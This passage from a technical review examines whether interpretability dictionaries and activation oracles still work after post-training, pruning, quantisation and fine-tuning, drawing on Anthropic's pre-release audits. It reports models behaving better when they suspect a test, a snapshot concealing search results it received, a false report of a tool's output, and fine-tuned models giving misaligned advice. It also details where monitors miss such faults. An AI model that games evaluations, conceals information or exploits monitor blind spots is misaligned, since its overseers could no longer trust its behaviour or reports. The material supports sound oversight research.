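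A rebuilt dictionary can also work poorly if it is trained on the wrong text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a follow-up by Kissane and colleagues, dictionaries trained on Qwen 1.5's chat model with web text failed to represent refusal with a few interpretable features. A dictionary trained on chats did better. A dictionary rebuilt on the right model but with the wrong text may therefore poorly represent the behavior an auditor wants to examine.

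### Old features in new roles

Kissane and colleagues took the successful transfers as a sign that base and chat activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues argue that similarity can't fully explain the transfers. They ran the same web text through both models of each pair and found that the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer. The base-model dictionaries still captured much of the difference on these tokens, with a reconstruction error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

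The two models often activated different features on these tokens. Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features per token, the two models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones, a pattern they call feature drift.

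Overlap can be low even when the role hasn't changed. A large dictionary can contain several near-duplicate features, and a small shift in the activation may replace one with another without changing the meaning.

Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence because it includes interventions. They computed a refusal direction in the chat model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. They then selected the 64 features in the base dictionary that responded most specifically to harmful requests, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only 5 features were on both lists.

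They combined the features in each list into the closest possible copy of the refusal direction, then removed that copy from the chat model's activations as it answered 100 harmful prompts. The share of safe responses fell from 100% to about 10% with the features found in the chat model, but only to about 70% with those found in the base model. Adding the chat-derived copy to harmless prompts caused refusals about half the time, compared with less than 5% for the base-derived copy.

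The base dictionary therefore already contained directions that control refusal in the chat model. But the chat-derived copy had a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the true direction, which leaves about three quarters of the true direction's squared length unaccounted for. Some of the remainder could belong to features that exist only in the chat model, which joint dictionaries are designed to find. The prompts were also formatted differently for the two models, so formatting may explain some of the difference between the lists.

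When post-training repurposes a feature, its old label can mislead auditors. For example, a feature labeled "legal disclaimers" in the base model might respond to harmful requests in the chat model, and an auditor who searches the labels for "harmful request" would miss it. An auditor monitoring the 64 features from the base model's list would be watching only 5 of the 64 that respond most specifically in the chat model.

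The repair that takes the least effort is to keep the directions and write new labels from texts run through the chat model. This needs no training, and the auditor may not have to relabel every feature. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features. An auditor could run the same text through both models, rank the features by how much their activity changed, and relabel the most changed ones first.

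### Pruned models

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda, a more careful pruning method, multiplies each weight's size by the typical strength of its input and removes the weights with the lowest products.

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, then compared the original dictionaries with new ones trained on the pruned models. On the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma, the original dictionary explained 86.7% of the variance and the new one 88.3%. In the splicing test, the original did better, raising the loss from 3.13 to 3.23, while the new one raised it to 3.30. This result may partly reflect how well Gupte and colleagues trained the new dictionary.

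The old dictionary did worse on the attention output, where it explained 80% of the variance and the new one explained 86%. On the MLP output they explained 63% and 75%, but that comparison looks unreliable. The loss before splicing should be the same for both dictionaries because the model is the same, yet the paper lists 5.06 for one and 3.13 for the other.

Gupte and colleagues also pruned the dictionary. With a quarter of its weights removed, it explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream, no better than the unpruned dictionary. Pruning a dictionary may save memory, but an auditor doesn't need to do it just because the developer pruned the model.

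Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, also applied Google DeepMind's dictionaries to pruned models. Their results for Gemma 3 1B show that good reconstruction can be misleading. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Version of Gemma 3 1B | Variance the old dictionary leaves unexplained | Perplexity |
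|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 1.1% | 64 |
| 30% of weights removed, Wanda | 1.6% | 822 |
| 50% removed, Wanda | 2.4% | 34,020 |
| 30% removed, magnitude | 2.4% | 333 |
| 50% removed, magnitude | 7.7% | over 1 million |

Borobia and colleagues conclude that people who prune with Wanda can keep their dictionaries up to moderate levels of pruning. But the dictionary still explains 97.6% of the variance in activations even in a useless model with a perplexity of 34,020. High explained variance therefore can't show that a model still computes what the dictionary's labels describe.

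The results for Gemma 2 2B are less clear. After removing half the weights with Wanda, Borobia and colleagues found 37% of the variance unexplained at layer 12, while Gupte and colleagues found 13%. Borobia and colleagues had already found 27% unexplained in the unpruned model, so different dictionaries or measurements probably account for much of the disagreement.

Borobia and colleagues report a more useful result for auditors who decide to rebuild their dictionaries. Fewer than 4% of features matched between two dictionaries trained on the same model from different random starting values. But 50% to 80% usually matched between a dictionary trained on the original model and one trained on a lightly pruned version, apparently because both started from the same random values. Reusing the starting values adds no expense and could let auditors keep many of their existing labels. Rare features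 matched more often than common ones, which should help auditors looking for unusual behaviour.

### Quantised models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, ran the same text through the original and quantised (lower-precision) versions of two models and applied the original dictionary to both. Duan then computed the correlation between each feature's activations in the two versions, and counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9.

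| Bits per weight | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma 2 2B: features surviving | Gemma 2 2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

Nearly every feature still works at 8 bits, but most don't at 4 bits, where more than half of the features in Gemma fall below a correlation of 0.5. At precisions in between, most of the affected features become less accurate without failing completely. These figures come from simple rounding, and Duan didn't test the methods developers often use to reduce rounding error.

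Duan emphasises that Gemma's perplexity improved at 7 bits although 18.7% of the features had degraded. A developer who checks only perplexity could ship a version on which many old readings are unreliable. But the perplexity figures are odd. The unquantised Gemma scored 459 on short blocks of text and 46 with longer context, whereas Gupte and colleagues' loss of 3.13 for a half-pruned Gemma corresponds to a perplexity of about 23, though on different text. A small improvement on such a poor baseline means little. In Pythia, perplexity rose at every step as features were lost, so a strict perplexity limit would have given some warning there.

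The feature counts depend on Duan's cutoff, but not on the perplexity figures. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of features survive with a cutoff of 0.8 and only 44% with a cutoff of 0.95. Like AUROC, correlation is unaffected by changes of scale, so a feature whose activations have all halved still has a correlation of 1.

An auditor can predict which features are at risk before anyone compresses the model. Duan divided Gemma's features into quarters by their strongest activation in the original model. After quantization to 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter survived, compared with 92% of the strongest. Magnitude pruning damaged largely the same features. Rarer features were no more fragile, but Duan counted only features active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which excluded over half of Gemma's dictionary. The excluded features could easily include one for an unusual kind of deception.

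### From reconstruction to audit findings

Most of these tests measure how well a dictionary reconstructs activations on average, which rare events barely affect. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000 and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. If an old dictionary misses it completely, total variance explained falls by about 0.001 percentage points. That drop would go unnoticed next to the 7–8% that Galichin and colleagues measured for ordinary post-training, but the audit might need that feature.

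Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries can reconstruct activations well even when researchers fix parts of the dictionaries at random values. This weakens the case for inferring from good reconstruction of a chat model's activations that an old dictionary's features are still the right ones. Galichin and colleagues' refusal experiment doesn't depend on that inference, but it covers only one behaviour in one model.

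Fine-tuning a dictionary can widen the gap between the two kinds of quality. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* also trained probes on the dictionaries' codes. After fine-tuning, probes that used the whole code worked as well as before, but probes restricted to the few most informative features remained worse. The code still contained the information, but it was spread over more features. This matters because an auditor usually reads a handful of features at a time.

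A new dictionary might also miss a problem that an old one misses. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that dictionaries did worse than simple linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. An old dictionary's failure in an audit is therefore evidence against reuse only if a rebuilt one would have succeeded.

Researchers could measure that difference by planting a known problem in a chat model, then giving one audit team the base model's dictionary and another team a newly trained one. None of these studies did this. Duan proposes a related experiment as the next step, which would test whether the damaged features change the results of audits on quantised models.

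## Anthropic's audits: one dictionary across training snapshots

Before several releases, Anthropic has trained a dictionary on one snapshot of a model and used it to audit other snapshots of the same model. This is a limited form of reuse, but none of the experiments on chat and compressed models used an old dictionary in an actual audit. The practice first appears in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which describes what Anthropic believes was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

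The audit responded to a problem with behavioural tests. As training went on, Sonnet 4.5's transcripts increasingly included remarks that it was being tested, and harmful behaviour rarely followed such remarks. Its good results could therefore overstate how well it would behave in real use. Researchers could discard the transcripts that mention a test, but this would help only if the model always stated its suspicion.

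### Comparing two snapshots

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity (how few features are active at once) "remained stable" on other snapshots. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on several sets of prompts and looked for the features whose activation, averaged over tokens, had changed most. In the simplest form, the score for feature i is

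Δ_i = (average of z_i in the final model) − (average of z_i in the early snapshot)

where z_i is the feature's entry in the code. The subtraction only makes sense if i refers to the same direction both times. Two separately trained dictionaries don't guarantee that, because most of their features may not match, even on the same model. With a single fixed dictionary, an auditor gets one number per feature, sorts the list and reads the labels at the top.

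On four sets of misalignment tests, features related to fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. A dash means the feature wasn't in the top ten.

| Feature | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1st | 5th | 1st | 3rd |
| Machine-generated text | 9th | 1st | 8th | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2nd | – | 9th |
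| Fictional content and entities | – | 7th | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4th | 9th | 1st |

The synthetic honeypots are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. They give the cleanest comparison because the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, which were identical for both snapshots. For the other three sets, the researchers included the model's responses, so some of the rise may reflect the final model writing more about tests.

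Many of the other features in the top ten were mundane, such as those for colons after JSON field names, C# code and word fragments. The researchers picked out the interesting features by hand and replaced the automatic labels of all five in the table with their own. The interpretation therefore depends heavily on whether "fake or suspicious content" is a fair description of the feature. The feature's direction makes the model more likely to output words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", which is some evidence for the label that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of example texts.

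On the honeypots, the features that became less active included one for mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model really had become better aligned.

### Real changes and stale readings

A feature's average activation can be higher in the final model even if that model doesn't represent the concept more strongly, because the dictionary may no longer fit the model. Suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(s − 1), where s measures how far the model's activation points in the feature's direction. If s is 0.5 on a honeypot prompt, the feature is off. If further training adds 1 to s on every text, the feature's activation on that prompt rises to 0.5, although the model distinguishes fake from real no better than before.

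A shift like that would also raise the feature's activation on ordinary text, so an auditor can test for it. Anthropic found minimal change in feature activations on random pre-training documents, which counts against a general shift. Activations changed a lot on random chat questions, but mostly in features for the formatting of chat turns. These two control sets are better evidence than the stability check that the "fake content" result is real, because the stability check can't show whether a single feature has kept its meaning.

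The method is less trustworthy when it finds nothing, because averaging over all tokens favours common features. If a deception feature rises by 10 on one token in 1,000, its average rises by 0.01. A formatting feature that rises by 1 on one token in 50 gains 0.02 and ranks higher. The dictionary also probably has over a million features, since one in the table is number 1,016,802, and a feature must outrank nearly all of them to reach the top ten. A concept that the model acquired after the dictionary's snapshot may have no feature at all. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but they concede that the experiments are "far from airtight".

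They made a second comparison that needed no dictionary. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers sampled text from

amplified logits = new logits + α(new logits − old logits)

where α = 0 gives the new model, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 exaggerates the difference between them. With Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made remarks about tests more frequent on the honeypots, and they often came earlier in the response. This supports the dictionary's result with a method that can't go stale, because it uses only the two models' current outputs. It also worked across a release, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, whereas the dictionary comparison stayed within Sonnet 4.5's own training.

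### Inhibiting the features

To find out whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers pushed the model's activations away from them at every token:

h′ = h − c·v

where v is a feature's direction and c sets the strength. They tried ten SAE features, four from the ranking and six that they found in other ways. They also tried four contrast vectors, each the difference between the activations for two opposed prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

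| | Honeypots (100 prompts) | Research sabotage (50 prompts) | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | over 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Misaligned actions, unmodified | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned actions, one vector inhibited | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | up to a few percent | 0% |
| Misaligned actions by Sonnet 4, unmodified | about 11% | over 40% | not given |

On the honeypots, all 14 vectors significantly reduced remarks about tests. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random SAE features at the same strength, which reduced the remarks less and produced no misaligned actions.

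Eight or nine bad responses in 100 are hard to attribute to chance, since none of the ten random features produced any. Most vectors had a weaker effect (1% to 5%) or none, and 1% is a single prompt. The random features are a matched control only for the SAE features. The contrast vectors varied in length, so some may have steered the model more strongly than the random features did.

In one scenario, the unmodified model refused to delete files that incriminated it, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic inhibited a contrast vector, the model deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic sees this as suggestive evidence that unspoken awareness of the test contributed to the refusal, but acknowledges the intervention may just have impaired the model's reasoning.

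When the researchers repeated the experiment on an earlier snapshot, nearly every vector eliminated remarks about tests, and misaligned actions rose more than in the final model. This is stronger evidence for reusing the dictionary than stable reconstruction error is, because it shows that the vectors controlled behaviour in both snapshots.

The difference in strength is harder to interpret. Anthropic attributes it to real improvement in the model between the two snapshots, but inhibiting the directions would also have less effect on the final model if they fitted it less well. The card doesn't specify how close the snapshot used to train the dictionary was to either of the two. Contrast vectors could help separate these explanations, because an auditor can recompute them from a pair of prompts for each snapshot instead of reusing vectors from another one.

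Even where the features affect behaviour, they would be a poor way to detect misaligned responses. The researchers sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot to each honeypot, 1,000 in all. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the four features from the ranking separated misaligned ones from aligned ones only slightly better than chance.

### A new dictionary for Opus 4.5

The findings influenced how Anthropic trained its next large model, Opus 4.5, released two months later. Anthropic removed training environments that it suspected of making the model more alert to tests, and used no honeypot-like prompts. It also trained a new dictionary, with about 3 million features, on the middle layer of an early post-training snapshot. Labelling all of them would cost between about $8,000 and $390,000 at the published prices per feature. A developer that applies one dictionary to every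 snapshot pays this once per model.

The new dictionary helped explain a case of apparent dishonesty. In an automated test, an early snapshot searched the web and received invented news reports that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. It told the user that interpretability research was progressing well and did not mention the reports. One active feature responded to prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document or search result. Others responded to ignoring such injections and to "holding back one's true thoughts". The model had apparently learned to ignore suspected attacks without mentioning them, while representing its silence as a kind of concealment.

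The researchers then looked for the same features in a random sample of transcripts from reinforcement learning and found the pattern in some of them. This kind of monitoring depends on reusing one dictionary, because the weights change throughout reinforcement learning and nobody could train and label a new dictionary for each version of the model.

A feature whose activity stays flat over training is harder to interpret than one whose activity rises. On the reinforcement learning transcripts, features for test awareness and deception showed no substantial increase over training. But on evaluations, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests increasingly often and ended at about the level of Sonnet 4.5. The two results needn't conflict, because the texts were different and most training tasks may give a model little reason to suspect a test. However, the dictionary came from an early snapshot, and later snapshots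 may represent tests along directions it doesn't cover. An auditor could check this by running the final model on transcripts in which it openly discusses a test. If the test-awareness feature stays inactive even there, its inactivity on other transcripts is only weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect a test.

Rebuilding the dictionary also made the two models harder to compare. Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on Opus 4.5 and concluded that test awareness affected its behaviour less than Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic calls this conclusion a judgement because the vectors and some of the tests had changed. The random control was also less clean this time, because inhibiting random features increased misaligned behaviour too, though less than inhibiting test awareness did.

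As before, the ranking of changed features was limited because a person still had to decide what the labels meant. "Narrative storytelling prose" rose to second place on two of the three misalignment tests and to eighth on the other, while several features for harmful content fell. The model may have come to treat the scenarios as harmless fiction, but Anthropic considers the significance unclear.

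### Several tools for Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, again on a post-training snapshot, and reported the same stability check. Comparing snapshots revealed nothing particularly concerning this time. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests, and features for AIs in science fiction became less active on the misalignment tests. On those tests, Sonnet 4.5's features for fake content had become more active.

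The researchers also used the dictionary to monitor a fraction of the training transcripts, tracking features for concepts chosen in advance. They estimate that a feature for panic and anxiety was meaningfully active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes.

The inhibition experiments used only contrast vectors. An auditor can recompute these for a new model with just a set of paired prompts, so this part of the audit no longer depended on a dictionary. The controls also improved, because the random vectors now came from pairs of sentences unrelated to alignment, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", and were therefore built in the same way as the real ones.

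Anthropic also reused an activation oracle, a tool that describes activations in words. The researchers fine-tuned it from an early snapshot and applied it to later ones, where they found its descriptions still "relevant and useful". The card gives no measurement to support this impression.

To estimate unspoken test awareness in the blackmail scenario, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response, had the oracle describe them, and counted the response as aware if any description mentioned a test. By this measure, awareness was very high, and steering reduced it without eliminating it. But because a single mention is enough, small errors by the oracle can greatly inflate the result. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test on 1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, about 40% of unaware responses will count as aware. At 2%, the figure is about 64%. A slight loss of accuracy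 on a later snapshot could therefore look like a large increase in hidden awareness.

A second tool can give some protection against false readings from a stale one. In one of the cases where an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the oracle described the text as Russian at the word "next", well before any Russian appeared. An SAE feature for Russia became active on the same word. Two tools trained differently are unlikely to go stale and produce the same false reading on the same word.

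Two interpretability methods can agree on what a model represents without showing what caused its behaviour. In another test, Opus 4.6 used a tool that returned the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, but claimed that the tool had returned the correct one, 491. Features for deception were active after the false claim, and the oracle described the response as deceptive. The researchers used an attribution graph, which traces how features influence one another to produce an output. It showed that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and had drawn on that answer instead of the tool's. The false claim therefore seems to have been a mistake that the model represented as deceptive only afterwards.

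### The record up to Mythos Preview

| Model | Tool | Trained on | Reported evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | SAE, middle layer | A post-training snapshot | Stable reconstruction error and sparsity |
| Opus 4.5 | SAE, middle layer, about 3 million features | An early post-training snapshot | None given with the description of the tool |
| Opus 4.6 | SAE, about two thirds of the way through | A post-training snapshot | Stable reconstruction error and sparsity |
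| Opus 4.6 | Activation oracle | An early snapshot | Descriptions of later snapshots still seemed useful |

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of its system card, Anthropic again trained an SAE on a post-training snapshot, at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Also according to the summary, the researchers found the features that mattered for a given behaviour by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would change the output. The card itself has one section on large-scale monitoring of activations on reinforcement learning transcripts and another on how post-training affected transgressive actions.

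None of these descriptions mentions a dictionary carried over from an earlier release, so Anthropic appears to build a new one for each model and reuse it only across that model's snapshots. Reuse across snapshots is the easiest kind, because they all come from the same pre-training run and some are probably separated by only a little training.

The schedule makes it hard to train a new dictionary for each snapshot. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for dangerous behaviour, received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24 and another on January 26. Anthropic was already correcting the published system card on February 6. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review before it released an early version widely to its own staff. A review that short has to rely on tools that already exist or take minutes to make.

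### Details the cards leave out

An outside auditor couldn't copy the practice from the cards. The accounts of the stability check don't give values for reconstruction error or sparsity, any limit beyond which Anthropic would have rejected the dictionary, the text used, or the amount of training between snapshots. The cards also don't give the cost of the dictionaries, so the saving from reuse is unknown.

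The most useful missing number is the failure rate. Anthropic reports successful checks for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and no failures. But system cards present findings, and a developer has little reason to describe a dictionary it tried and discarded. Even if no failures went unreported, two successes in two releases are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 78%.

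These omissions matter more as the risks grow, because when an audit finds nothing concerning, readers need to know how well its tools could have detected a problem. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment in Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

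Anthropic could also have tested reuse across a release by applying the Opus 4.5 dictionary to Opus 4.6 and measuring reconstruction error and sparsity, as it did between snapshots. The two models are a good pair for this test because they share a cutoff date for public web data and so may come from the same pre-training run. Anthropic does not mention such a test in its description of the Opus 4.6 dictionary.

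## Fine-tuned models examined with tools built before the fine-tuning

To measure how often an old dictionary misses faults, researchers can fine-tune a model to misbehave in a chosen way, then check whether a tool built for the original model reveals the misbehavior. Anthropic's audits couldn't measure this because nobody knew all the faults in the audited models.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

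Fine-tuning a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before post-training, using some of its pre-training text. They then applied the SAE unchanged to the chat model, both before and after fine-tuning. The SAE therefore had to still work after two updates, the ordinary post-training and the fine-tuning under study. They expected it to work because they thought the representations that matter most for generalisation form during pre-training.

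They ran 44 prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the dictionary's 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose. Anthropic used the same subtraction between snapshots. They averaged the ranking over nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000 features. Then they added each feature's direction to the original chat model's activations and selected the ten features that most strongly produced misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers at or below 10%.

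The most powerful of the ten was a "toxic persona" feature. In pre-training text, it responded most to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues also checked its label against chats, where the feature responded to jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. It ranked only 10th by rise in activation, and the other nine ranked between 31st and 573rd, so an auditor who read only the top ten labels would have missed nine of the features that control the behaviour.

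Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the old direction still had the expected effect after both updates. It increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, though a feature for satire did increase those. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar results for four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering single features caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought misaligned models back to nearly their normal rate of misaligned answers.

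The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined. This result is partly circular because they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. Their experiments that mixed good and bad training examples are more convincing. With 5% bad examples, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only once the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

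Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early-warning system. However, a model trained on 5% bad data may never misbehave, so an auditor who flagged it could be wrong. The feature's activation shows that the training data affected the model, but it doesn't measure how much of that effect will reach users.

The researchers chose the 44 prompts to bring out misbehaviour they already knew about. To test whether the prompts were necessary, they ranked the features again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, a list short enough for a person to read. Testing whether those features cause harm still requires a way to recognise it.

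### Frozen dictionaries compared with simpler measures

Wang and colleagues report faster progress with the SAE than with simpler methods, but an auditor would want a measured comparison. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested them every ten training steps. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

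Their preferred tool was a set of seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They obtained these as contrast vectors from the original model, using opposed system prompts such as one that calls it a safe AI and one that tells it it has no safety constraints. At each checkpoint they then computed

Δs = (h̄_now − h̄_start)·d

where d is a trait direction and h̄ is the average activation over 115 neutral prompts. They trained a regressor for each model to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven values of Δs.

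They did the same with several alternatives, including an SAE trained on the original model's activations. They trained the regressors on four datasets and tested them on three new ones, with 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One direction for an "evil" persona | 3.7% | 25.5% |
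| Seven main directions of change | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |

The SAE did worse than the length of the shift, a single number that can be computed without a dictionary. Other versions of the SAE regressor missed up to 41.9%. Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the SAE was only somewhat better than random.

The trait directions are old tools too, because Nghiem and colleagues computed them from the original model and never updated them. The comparison therefore favours a few well-chosen old directions over a large old dictionary, at least for a known problem. The results also depend on the regressor. With the simple linear one that gave the SAE's best result, the trait directions missed 16.6% of unsafe checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

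The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage because of how Nghiem and colleagues used it. They describe encoding the average shift itself, which is a different kind of input from the activations they trained the SAE on. Wang and colleagues instead encoded each model's activations and then compared the features. In the earlier example, a feature's activation was ReLU(s − 1), with s measured along the feature's direction. If fine-tuning raises s from 2 to 2.5 on every token, the feature's activation rises from 1 to 1.5. But encoding only the shift of 0.5 gives ReLU(0.5 − 1), which is 0, so the change disappears.

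The trait monitor, too, does poorly without examples of the problem. When Nghiem and colleagues trained the regressors without any dataset that had made all four models dangerous, the monitor missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. It also gave little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

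The monitor's alarm threshold, calibrated on models fine-tuned with small adapters, transferred less well than its directions. On models whose weights had all changed, AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.93, but the old threshold missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. The monitor failed even after recalibration if the starting model was already misaligned, so an auditor who measures change from an earlier release has to be confident that the earlier release was sound.

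Chopra's experiments with Gemma 3 1B help explain why an SAE dictionary can be sensitive to fine-tuning but still give poor warning of safety changes. During training on maths problems, the similarity between the old and new SAE codes at layer 22 fell from 0.79 after 400 examples to 0.71 after 2,000. Training the model to refuse harmful requests also lowered it to 0.71, so the amount of change in the codes couldn't show whether the training had changed safety behaviour or arithmetic.

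An auditor would have to look at which features changed, and Chopra's attempt to do this shows how easily the method can affect the result. Chopra reports that safety training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and that no other task disrupted more features at the earlier layer than at the later one. But the method collected ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, not the total number of disrupted features. Similarly, the finding that 40% of the disrupted features in a reasoning task concerned computer code is based on four features out of ten.

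### Questions to an oracle trained on the original model

A dictionary can describe a change only in terms of its own features, while an activation-to-text interpreter could in principle describe an unfamiliar combination. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) tested this on fine-tuned models that were not used to train the interpreter.

Each oracle is a copy of a chat model with a small trained adapter. The researchers write a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" and put placeholder tokens in front of it. After the second layer, they add the activation they want to examine, v, to the activation h at each placeholder:

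h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

This rescales v to the same length as h. It also makes the oracle easier to reuse, because an update that changes only the length of the activations doesn't change the oracle's input, although one that rotates them still would.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest are tasks where the oracle guesses the words before or after an activation. All the activations came from the original chat models. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

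Karvonen and colleagues then applied the oracles unchanged to fine-tuned versions of the same models. The prompts never contained the hidden information in readable form.

| What fine-tuning had added | Model | Oracle's accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model hints at but never uses ("Taboo") | Gemma 2 9B, 20 versions | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
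| Obedience to encoded instructions that the model won't reveal | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Facts about 100 invented people | Three open models | about 14% | about 5% for an untrained copy of the model |

These results show that an interpreter built before fine-tuning can read some of what fine-tuning adds. They don't show how much reuse reduces accuracy, because they include no comparison with oracles trained on the fine-tuned models themselves. The 79% failure rate on Taboo could arise because the oracle predates the fine-tuning or because the task is too hard for a new oracle as well.

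Asking the model directly sometimes worked better than using the oracle. In the third test, the fine-tuned models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people. The researchers who designed the secret-keeping tests had the target model continue a user message beginning "The secret is". Methods of this kind, which need no access to activations, beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks. An oracle is most useful when the model won't answer honestly, but auditors often don't know when that is the case.

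An oracle also answers when it lacks the information to do so correctly. On Taboo, about four in five of its answers were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues hadn't trained it to express uncertainty. An auditor would need other evidence to identify the correct answers.

Training a new oracle takes only 10 GPU-hours, so few auditors would keep an old one just to save that compute. Reuse saves more when there are many versions to examine. For twenty fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, training separate oracles would take 200 GPU-hours, while training a shared one would take 10. An old oracle may also have an advantage, since a new one copied from a model trained to hide a secret could inherit that model's tendency not to name the secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) investigates blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles, also using Taboo models.

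### Subtracting the activations

An auditor who still has the original model can look for changes without any old tool. The auditor runs the same text through both models and subtracts the activations:

d = h_new − h_old

Much of what the activations represent about the text cancels out, leaving the effect of the fine-tuning. If training on risky financial advice pushes every activation slightly towards that subject, the push shows up in d even when the text is about something else. This works after fine-tuning because the two models still largely share an activation space, but it wouldn't work after a new pre-training run.

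In 2025, Minder and colleagues developed the Activation Difference Lens, a method for reading such differences. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, the method adds d to the model's activations to exaggerate the change in its writing. It also inserts d into a prompt and asks the model to describe it. Finding the right strength takes about 100 trial outputs per task, and the best results come when the model is close to incoherent.

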